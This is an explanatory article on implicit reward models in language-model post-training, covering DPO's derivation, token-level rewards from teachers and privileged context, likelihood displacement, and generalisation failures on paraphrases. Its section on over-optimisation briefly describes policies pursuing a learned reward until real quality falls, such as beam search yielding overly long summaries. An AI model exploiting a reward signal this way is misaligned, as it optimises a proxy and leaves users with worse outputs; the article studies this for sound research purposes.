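# Implicit reward models in language model post-training, and what a learned token reward measures

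## How a language model's own probabilities can serve as a reward

An implicit reward model scores text by comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to it. Most commonly, the two are the same model before and after a stage of training. The score is positive if training made the text more probable and negative if it made the text less probable. Researchers use these scores instead of a separately trained reward model, both to rank finished answers and to score the individual steps and words inside an answer, for which human labels are expensive.

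### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end. A response sampled this way during training or testing is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards for their actions, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, so a language model is a policy.

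The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the text before it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it in this form:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.04. Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and their probabilities are too small to work with easily, so researchers use logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so in this example the natural logarithm of 0.04 is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22. Because the total is a sum, each token's contribution can be examined separately, and every token-level score discussed below depends on this.

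### How post-training normally uses a reward

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so the resulting model cannot distinguish preferred outputs from poor ones. Post-training follows, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses from a curated set. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a score determines which become more probable. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply the score by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. Most other tasks have no such checker, so the score has to come from human judgement.

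Comparisons between two responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, labellers therefore see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links these picks to a hidden reward r for each response:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

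If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, labellers should prefer A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt.

Developers cannot observe the hidden rewards, so they train a model to estimate them. An explicit reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top. This layer converts the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes from the prompt and response, into a single score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

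Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its responses score higher, but with a restraint. The quantity to maximise is

(average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the language model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: the average, over responses drawn from π, of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how much reward a given amount of drift must bring in to be worthwhile.

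Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the reference model. An explicit reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, so a high score on other responses may mean nothing. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues note that standard implementations apply the penalty token by token, reducing each token's reward by β times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This log-ratio was used as a penalty before anyone used it as a reward.

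### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

An explicit reward model scores a finished response, but the policy produces that response one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the only randomness is in which token is drawn.

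In this picture, the learned reward normally comes once, at the end token. A score for the finished response is an outcome reward, while a process reward scores each step. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares training on outcomes alone to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out the result of each game but not which moves produced it. Working out how much each token or step contributed is the problem of credit assignment.

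Reinforcement learning has exact terms for such contributions, which a small invented example can illustrate. A model is solving the equation 2x + 3 = 11 and has just written "2x =". It gives a probability of 0.7 to the token "8" and 0.3 to the token "14", which results from adding 3 instead of subtracting it. When the model continues from "8", it reaches the right final answer in 90% of rollouts. From "14", it does so in only 10%, when a later line corrects the error. A right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0.

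The action value of a token, written Q, is the expected outcome if a given policy continues the text after that token. Here, Q is 0.9 for "8" and 0.1 for "14". The value of the position before the choice is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A token's advantage is its action value minus the value of the position, so the advantage is +0.24 for "8" and −0.56 for "14".

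The advantage is close to what people usually mean when they call a move good or bad, since it compares the move with how well the policy would do on average from the same position. It also depends on the policy that continues after the move. A model that rechecked every line would recover from "14" more often, so the same slip would have a less negative advantage.

A typical training update raises a sampled token's log-probability when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting the value of the position makes these updates much less noisy without changing their average.

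Estimating action values takes a lot of compute, whether by sampling many continuations from each position or by training a second network, the value model, to predict them. Methods that need less compute calculate one advantage for the whole response and apply it to every token. As Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, this gives a decisive step in the algebra the same credit as routine formatting.

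### The implicit reward and the token reward

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is also a heavy procedure. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can greatly affect the policy that learns from it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labellers' comparisons directly. A reward is still present, but it now sits in the policy's probabilities. The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is

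β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The implicit reward is the log-ratio from the KL penalty with its sign reversed. A policy that best balances reward against the penalty departs from the reference model only as far as the reward justifies, so we can infer the reward from the size of the departure, up to a constant for each prompt.

Razin and colleagues stress that the two kinds of reward model differ very little. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying a linear layer to the hidden representation, while an implicit one computes it from the probabilities of the response's tokens. The implicit reward for a response can therefore rise only if the response becomes more probable.

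The score can be computed for any language model paired with a reference model, whatever the training between them was for. If a model is fine-tuned on sea shanties, its implicit reward relative to the original model will be higher for text that resembles a sea shanty. Whether the score measures quality therefore depends on what went into the training, not on the formula alone.

Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the implicit reward does too. *Se-DPO* (2026), a proposal for giving tokens different weights in DPO, states the share of a single token, its token reward, as

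β × (ln π(token | text so far) − ln π_ref(token | text so far))

If a token has a probability of 0.20 under the trained model and 0.10 under the reference model, and β is 0.1, its reward is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069. A token whose probability halved would get −0.069, and one whose probability stayed the same would get zero. The implicit reward of the response is the sum of its token rewards, so a doubling at one token and a halving at another cancel out.

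### Four sources of the ratio

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same ratio between the two distributions but allows training without preference data, on responses labelled only by whether the final answer is correct. It then uses the ratio to compute a score at each step or token.

In on-policy distillation, the subject of the Thinking Machines Lab post, a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the token-level reward as the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so the reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does.

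Self-distillation does not use a stronger model. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, then add feedback such as a runtime error or a correct solution to its context and recompute the probabilities of the tokens it had already written. Material that is in the context during scoring but not when the model writes its answer is called privileged context.

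| Source of the ratio | Distribution in the numerator | Distribution in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | The model after training on comparisons | The reference model, usually the same model before that training |
| Outcome labels | The model after training on responses marked right or wrong | The reference model |
| Teacher model | The teacher, on text that the student wrote | The student, on the same text |
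| Same model with extra information | The model with privileged context | The same model without it |

Nguyen and colleagues also study a variant score that compares one model under two contexts, a helpful explanation and a plausible but incorrect one. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the word "reward" more narrowly, for the teacher's log-probability alone, and treat the full difference between teacher and student as the weight of the update.

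The ratio's role in training also depends on its source. With preference training or outcome labels, it measures a change that training has already made, whereas with a teacher or privileged context it shows the direction in which the student's probabilities will move, towards those in the numerator. The teacher and self-distillation signals are defined above without β, so probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 give a token reward of 0.693, ten times the figure in the earlier example.

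### What the ratio leaves open

In the equation example, suppose that training raises the probability of the token "8" from 0.35 under the reference model to 0.70, and that of "So", which opens the next line, from 0.10 to 0.20. Both probabilities double, so with β at 0.1 each token has a reward of 0.069. The rewards are equal even though "8" has an advantage of +0.24 and "So" has an advantage of zero, assuming any other opening would have led to the right answer just as often.

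Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the likelihood score from an action value for privileged context in general. The score measures how a model's prediction changes when its context contains more information, whereas an action value measures how the expected outcome changes with the choice of token. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about teachers in standard distillation, where the weights reflect the teacher's local preference and not the verified outcome of the response.

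The ratio could still rank tokens much as their advantages would if labellers' comparisons follow quality closely, or if a teacher's probabilities are higher exactly for the tokens that improve the chance of success. But the ratio measures the difference between two distributions, while a reward should measure how good a choice was.

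## What preference training guarantees about a whole response's reward

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proved that, for whole responses, the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO equals the hidden reward behind the labellers' choices, apart from a constant for each prompt. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but real training meets its assumptions only in part.

### From the best policy to a reward

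The starting point is the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Dividing it by −β turns the task into minimising the average, over responses drawn from π, of

ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β

Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

ln( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

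The expression in square brackets is the reference probability of a response multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum over all possible responses is the normalising constant, or partition function:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

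π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Compared with the reference model, π* multiplies a response's odds against any other response by exp(1/β) for each extra point of reward. This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

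This solution was known before DPO. As Rafailov and colleagues note, it is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate. They instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the second term cancels:

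P(A preferred to B) = σ(implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). DPO puts the model in training in the place of π* and fits this probability to the labellers' choices with the same loss as for an explicit reward model. The policy that is optimal for the fitted reward is then the trained model itself.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the formula gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. The weight is 0.5 at first, 0.12 once the preferred response's reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and 0.88 if it is two points lower. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight,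 the model could degenerate.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 1.359 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 |
| Implicit reward | 0.380 | −0.620 | −0.620 |

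The third row sums to Z = 1.859, whose logarithm is 0.620, and each implicit reward is the true reward minus 0.620. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so A is still one point above B and C, which tie even though B is 1.5 times as probable as C.

Implicit rewards do not preserve the absolute levels of the true rewards. True rewards of 101, 100 and 100 would lead to the same best policy and the same implicit rewards. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, or all equally bad, each has an implicit reward of zero.

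Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. On a second, easier prompt, the reference model might already give a probability of 0.95 to responses with a true reward of 1 and 0.05 to responses with a true reward of 0. A response to this prompt with a true reward of 1 would have an implicit reward of 0.032, while response A above has the same true reward but an implicit reward of 0.380.

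Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same best policy. They also prove that each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β × ln(π / π_ref), the one for which Z(x) is 1. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that an explicit reward model can represent under the Bradley–Terry formula.

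Some methods keep the normalising constant, Z. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trains on absolute rewards for single responses, which it converts into quantiles. If a response's quantile is the share of the reference model's responses that it matches or beats, the reference model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (ignoring ties). Z is then β × (exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, or 1.718 when β is 1, so it doesn't have to be estimated. A quantile still ranks a response only against others to the same prompt, so a high quantile may not indicate a good response where the reference model is weak.

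### What the proof assumes

A group of labellers may make choices that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of three rewards reproduces these majorities, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

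The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network stops training after a limited number of steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimises a known reward. They had GPT-2-large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier both to choose the preferred completion in each pair and to measure the result. At any given distance from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores. This is good evidence about the policy, but the experiment did not compare the implicit rewards of individual completions with the classifier's scores.

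The guarantee also assumes enough comparisons. If labellers would choose A over B 73% of the time, the correct gap between the rewards is 1. But preference datasets often record only one choice per pair, and the loss on a single choice keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Only the other pairs, the limits of the network and the end of training keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

The comparisons must also cover the responses the model could give. Suppose labellers in the three-response example compare only A and B. The loss then fixes the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B at 1 but doesn't constrain C. The correct policy satisfies this, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.410 for A, 0.090 for B and 0.500 for C. Its implicit rewards are −0.199, −1.199 and 0.916, so C gets the highest reward even though no labeller has seen it.

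Without these assumptions, the ratio may not track quality, as with the model fine-tuned on sea shanties. If we treat the implicit reward of any language model π as the true reward, Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × (π / π_ref), which is the sum of π's probabilities, or 1. The model is therefore exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, whatever that reward favours. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues reach the same conclusion for single tokens and add that the resulting reward may not be well behaved. Even when the ratio is fitted to good comparisons, the guarantee does not cover accuracy on new data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit reward models consistently did worse on such data than explicit ones.

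### A ceiling for good responses and no floor for bad ones

Because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, there is a limit to how high the implicit rewards of good responses can go. Suppose that the good responses to a prompt have a total probability of p under the reference model and that training gives all of them the same implicit reward s. Each becomes exp(s/β) times as probable, so their new total is p × exp(s/β). This total cannot exceed 1, which means that

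s ≤ β × ln(1/p)

When β is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.035 if the reference model produces good responses half the time (p = 0.5), 0.005 if it does so 90% of the time, and 0.230 if it does so 1% of the time. The average reward of the good responses, weighted by their reference probabilities, has the same limit, so a single good response can score above the ceiling only if others score below it.

The implicit reward of a bad response has no corresponding floor, because it falls without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. With β at 0.05, a response whose probability falls to a thousandth of its former level has an implicit reward of −0.345, about ten times as far from zero as the 0.035 ceiling.

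In the three-response example, where β is 1, A's implicit reward cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. Raising A's true reward from 1 to 5 increases its implicit reward only from 0.380 to 0.686, while the implicit rewards of B and C each fall from −0.620 to −4.314. Most of the increase in the gap between A and the other two responses therefore comes from the lower implicit rewards of B and C.

A fixed threshold for acceptable answers would therefore work badly. On prompts that the reference model already handles well, most good answers score close to zero, so a threshold of 0.1 would reject nearly all of them.

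### Why preferred responses become less probable

DPO often makes both preferred and rejected responses less probable, with the rejected ones falling further. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards.

*From r to Q* explains part of the decline by the choice of reference model. If responses come from the reference model, their average implicit reward after training is

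−β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This average is zero before training and negative once the two models differ. In the three-response example, it is 0.5 × 0.380 − 0.5 × 0.620 = −0.120, even though the policy is the best possible. A falling average on text typical of the reference model is therefore not evidence that training has failed.

Whether preferred responses are typical of the reference model depends on how developers prepared that model. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues recommended using the fine-tuned model that wrote the dataset's responses as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune another model on the preferred responses and use it instead, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data. If the fine-tuning works well, the preferred responses look like samples from the reference model, and their average implicit reward has to fall.

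*From r to Q* tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. When the model was fine-tuned before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. The argument is exact only if the reference model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, which a fine-tuned model does approximately at best. It also doesn't determine how far the rewards will fall or which responses will gain the lost probability.

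Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, study the simultaneous fall, which they call likelihood displacement, following a 2024 paper by Razin and colleagues. They list earlier explanations, such as close similarity between the two responses in a pair, and argue that none covers every method. For example, SimPO, a variant of DPO, has no reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token as its reward. It can show the same displacement, so the choice of reference model cannot explain every case.

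Their explanation is that the loss does not contain the normalising constant. Lowering the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, some of which may be harmful. This happened in the example where labellers compared only A and B, and the probability of C rose to 0.500. A summary of the work for Apple, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, makes the more cautious claim that the missing constant is responsible "in part".

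### Over-optimisation and its remedies

Over-optimisation means pursuing a learned reward so far that real quality stops improving or declines. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight late drop in their dialogue results was an example.

*From r to Q* gives a clearer example with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. For a policy that is optimal for some reward, searching for probable text is equivalent to searching for text with a high reward after subtracting the KL penalty. On a summarization task, keeping five candidates improved win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15% over ordinary generation. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell.

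Im and colleagues try to prevent over-optimisation by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

λ × ( ln [ (p(preferred) + p(rejected)) / (p_ref(preferred) + p_ref(rejected)) ] )²

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so it doesn't become vanishingly small for long responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still move probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, but the loss now increases if their total changes.

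In the example where labellers compared only A and B, a strict version of this penalty would hold the total probability of A and B at 0.8. The probabilities of A, B and C would then be 0.655, 0.145 and 0.200. This is much closer to the best policy than the version with C at 0.500, but the best policy gives A and B a total of 0.892. The penalty amounts to assuming that C's probability should not change, because the comparisons contain no information about C.

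The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, after training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. N-DPO is DPO with the penalty and length-normalised probabilities. DPO+SFT and DPOP are older remedies that directly raise the probability of preferred responses. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare the responses with GPT-4's and corrects for length. The benchmark column is the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the last column shows how often the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

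| Method | Win rate (%) | Change on benchmarks (points) | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.72 | −3.25 | 74.71 |
| N-DPO | 24.97 | +3.04 | 77.20 |
| DPO+SFT | 4.12 | +0.53 | 37.67 |
| DPOP | 15.92 | +1.38 | 61.92 |

N-DPO's win rate was about 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 20%. N-DPO also had a higher win rate than DPO on the two other models, from Mistral and the OLMo project. Adding the penalty to SimPO lowered the win rate slightly on Llama and raised it on OLMo, but the benchmark scores on OLMo fell by almost five points.

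The DPO+SFT row shows that keeping preferred responses probable doesn't ensure that the implicit reward ranks pairs correctly. It ranked fewer than 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Raising the probability of one response in a pair can also raise the probability of the other, and the ranking depends on the difference between their rewards.

Im and colleagues also found that the decline under DPO is concentrated in a few tokens. For most tokens, the log-ratio between the trained Llama model and its reference lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A log-ratio of −10 means the token has become about 22,000 times less probable, so one such token can outweigh small gains at dozens of others. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme drops and changed other tokens little. Im and colleagues suggest that this concentration explains why DPO improves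 what a model writes even as preferred responses become less probable.

### Scoring without the reference model

Computing an implicit reward requires running two language models on the same text, so leaving out the reference model would save compute. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows what the remaining score would measure:

β × ln π*(y | x) = r(x, y) + β × ln π_ref(y | x) − β × ln Z(x)

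The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the score is the true reward plus a bonus for text that was already probable under the reference model. In the three-response example, B would score 0.405 above C, although their true rewards are equal.

For real responses, the bonus can be larger than the reward. If the reference model gives tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.5, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −69 and a 300-token response has −208. With β at 0.05, the shorter response gains 6.9 points over the longer one from its length alone.

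Early tests of DPO models supported keeping the reference model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. Ten DPO models were clearly less accurate when scored without their reference models. *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of reward models, still requires the reference model to evaluate a DPO model.

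Yuan and colleagues got a different result in mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions, then used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions that other models had written to MATH benchmark problems. Averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions, the selected solutions were correct 50.4% of the time when both training and scoring used the reference model and 50.3% when neither did. Selecting by the Llama model's log-probabilities before DPO training gave 45.8%, and a single unselected solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average.

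Yuan and colleagues infer that the reference model could already distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones well. Dividing by its probabilities then removes useful information, because a good step gets a low reward when both models assign it high probability. They also argue that leaving out the reference model is equivalent to using a uniform one, whose constant cancels when scores are compared. The constant cancels only between texts of equal length, because a uniform reference model contributes another factor for each extra token.

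The two results may differ because the researchers compared different kinds of responses. In Yuan and colleagues' test, all the solutions to a problem came from one model, so they probably had similar style and length, and the bonus from the reference model would have mainly reflected correctness. Yuan and colleagues also judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step, which limits the effect of total length. Many RewardBench pairs contain very different texts, such as a response from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, or a refusal and a harmful answer. For these pairs, the reference model's probabilities may depend mostly on style and length.

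Even in mathematics, the results varied with the source of the solutions. When the model chose among 64 solutions written by Mistral's 7B model, removing the reference from training and scoring lowered accuracy from 28.8% to 25.6%. For solutions by the 70B Llama model, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 74.0%. The reference may therefore matter more when another family of models wrote the text, but differences of two or three points on 500 problems are too small to settle this.

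## Wording, length and meaning: what the score of a whole response responds to

The implicit reward matches the labellers' hidden reward exactly only for an ideally trained model. A real model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and its implicit reward has usually been less accurate on unseen responses than explicit reward models trained on the same comparisons. The best-supported explanation is that an implicit reward depends more on the exact words of a response, and less on their meaning, than an explicit reward model does.

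### Accuracy on new datasets

In 2024, Lin, Seto and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. From each of three language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, they trained a reward model of each kind on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, or HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, both labelled by people. They then measured how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher, both on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

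On held-out pairs from the training dataset, both kinds of reward model averaged about 77% accuracy. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. The average gap ranged from 1.0 point for Gemma-7B trained on Arena to 4.9 points for Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF. The implicit model was more accurate in a few cases. For Gemma-2B trained on Arena, it was ahead by about a point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset.

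A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward model was less accurate in both tests.

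They also tested whether the gap affects training. In iterative DPO, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. After one round of ordinary DPO, Gemma-2B had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% when an explicit reward model picked the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit one did.

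### How one comparison changes other scores

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause by calculating how a training update on one pair changes the score of a response outside that pair. To simplify the calculation, they held the network's hidden representations fixed, so training changes only the last layer. In an explicit reward model, the last layer is the linear layer that computes the score. In an implicit one, it is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and converts a hidden representation into next-token probabilities.

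Suppose the update uses a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The explicit reward of another response ȳ, to a prompt x̄, then changes by

η × g × ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

η is the learning rate, h is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and g is a positive weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair badly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The reward of ȳ therefore rises if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. The words of ȳ affect the change only through this representation, which captures much of their meaning.

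The change in an implicit reward is, to a close approximation for small η,

η × g × β² × [ Σ ρ(ȳₖ, y⁺ₗ) × ⟨h(x̄, ȳ before k), h(x, y⁺ before l)⟩ − Σ ρ(ȳₖ, y⁻ₗ) × ⟨h(x̄, ȳ before k), h(x, y⁻ before l)⟩ ]

Each sum covers every combination of a token k in the new response and a token l in the training response. The inner products compare the text before the two tokens, and the coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the training response, it is

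ρ(a, b) = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's position) − P(b in a's position) + overlap

The overlap is the product of a token's probabilities in the two positions, summed over the vocabulary. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, and usually negative when they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

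Suppose labellers prefer the answer "yes" to "no", and the model gives the four possible one-token answers the probabilities in the table. The overlap is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34. Every answer follows the same prompt, so the inner products are all equal, and each reward changes in proportion to the last column.

| Answer | Probability | ρ with "yes" (preferred) | ρ with "no" (rejected) | Difference |
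|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.36 | +0.70 |
| certainly | 0.2 | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.94 | −1.30 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.30 |

"Certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as the preferred answer, "yes", and it loses exactly as much as "nope". If "no" had been more probable than "yes" before the update, "certainly" and "nope" would have gained equal amounts of reward. The comparison doesn't help the implicit reward rank "certainly" above "nope" in either case. An explicit reward model can learn this ranking from the same comparison if its hidden representation of "certainly" is close to that of "yes" and its representation of "nope" is close to that of "no".

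### Tokens that training never used

Razin and colleagues prove that this failure can last throughout training. Their theorem assumes fixed hidden representations, single-token training responses, a sufficiently small learning rate, and training pairs that both kinds of reward model can rank perfectly. The responses in the test pairs are also single tokens, none of which appeared as a response in training.

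Under these conditions, both models learn to rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training. Each update changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens in the training pair. For a given prompt, this multiplies the probabilities of all other tokens by a common factor, so their implicit rewards remain equal even when the hidden representations are informative.

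As the explicit model trains, its linear layer approaches the direction of the max-margin separator, the smallest layer that scores every preferred training response at least one point above the rejected one. The model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. That could be all the test pairs if the representations group answers by meaning, or very few if they don't.

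The theorem describes an extreme case, because real responses share many tokens with the training data and real training also changes the hidden representations. Im and Li (2025) proved a more favourable result under similar conditions, showing that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses appeared in training.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments without the theorem's restrictions, training every parameter and using responses of ordinary length. In the simplest experiment, each prompt was a question about whether the model agrees with a statement from the Persona dataset. For training, they wrote four responses that express agreement, which were always preferred, and four that express disagreement. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases, such as "certainly" for "yes".

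Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still had perfect accuracy, while the implicit ones had an accuracy of 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts. These are averages over four language models of 1B to 1.5B parameters.

An accuracy of 0.02 means the implicit reward almost always preferred the wrong paraphrase, which is much worse than the 0.5 in the theorem. The wording of the paraphrases may have contributed to this. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing responses in the training data, but none of the agreeing ones. Training would have made "My" less probable as an opening and so lowered the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. This would still be an effect of wording, but with other paraphrases the result might have been closer to chance.

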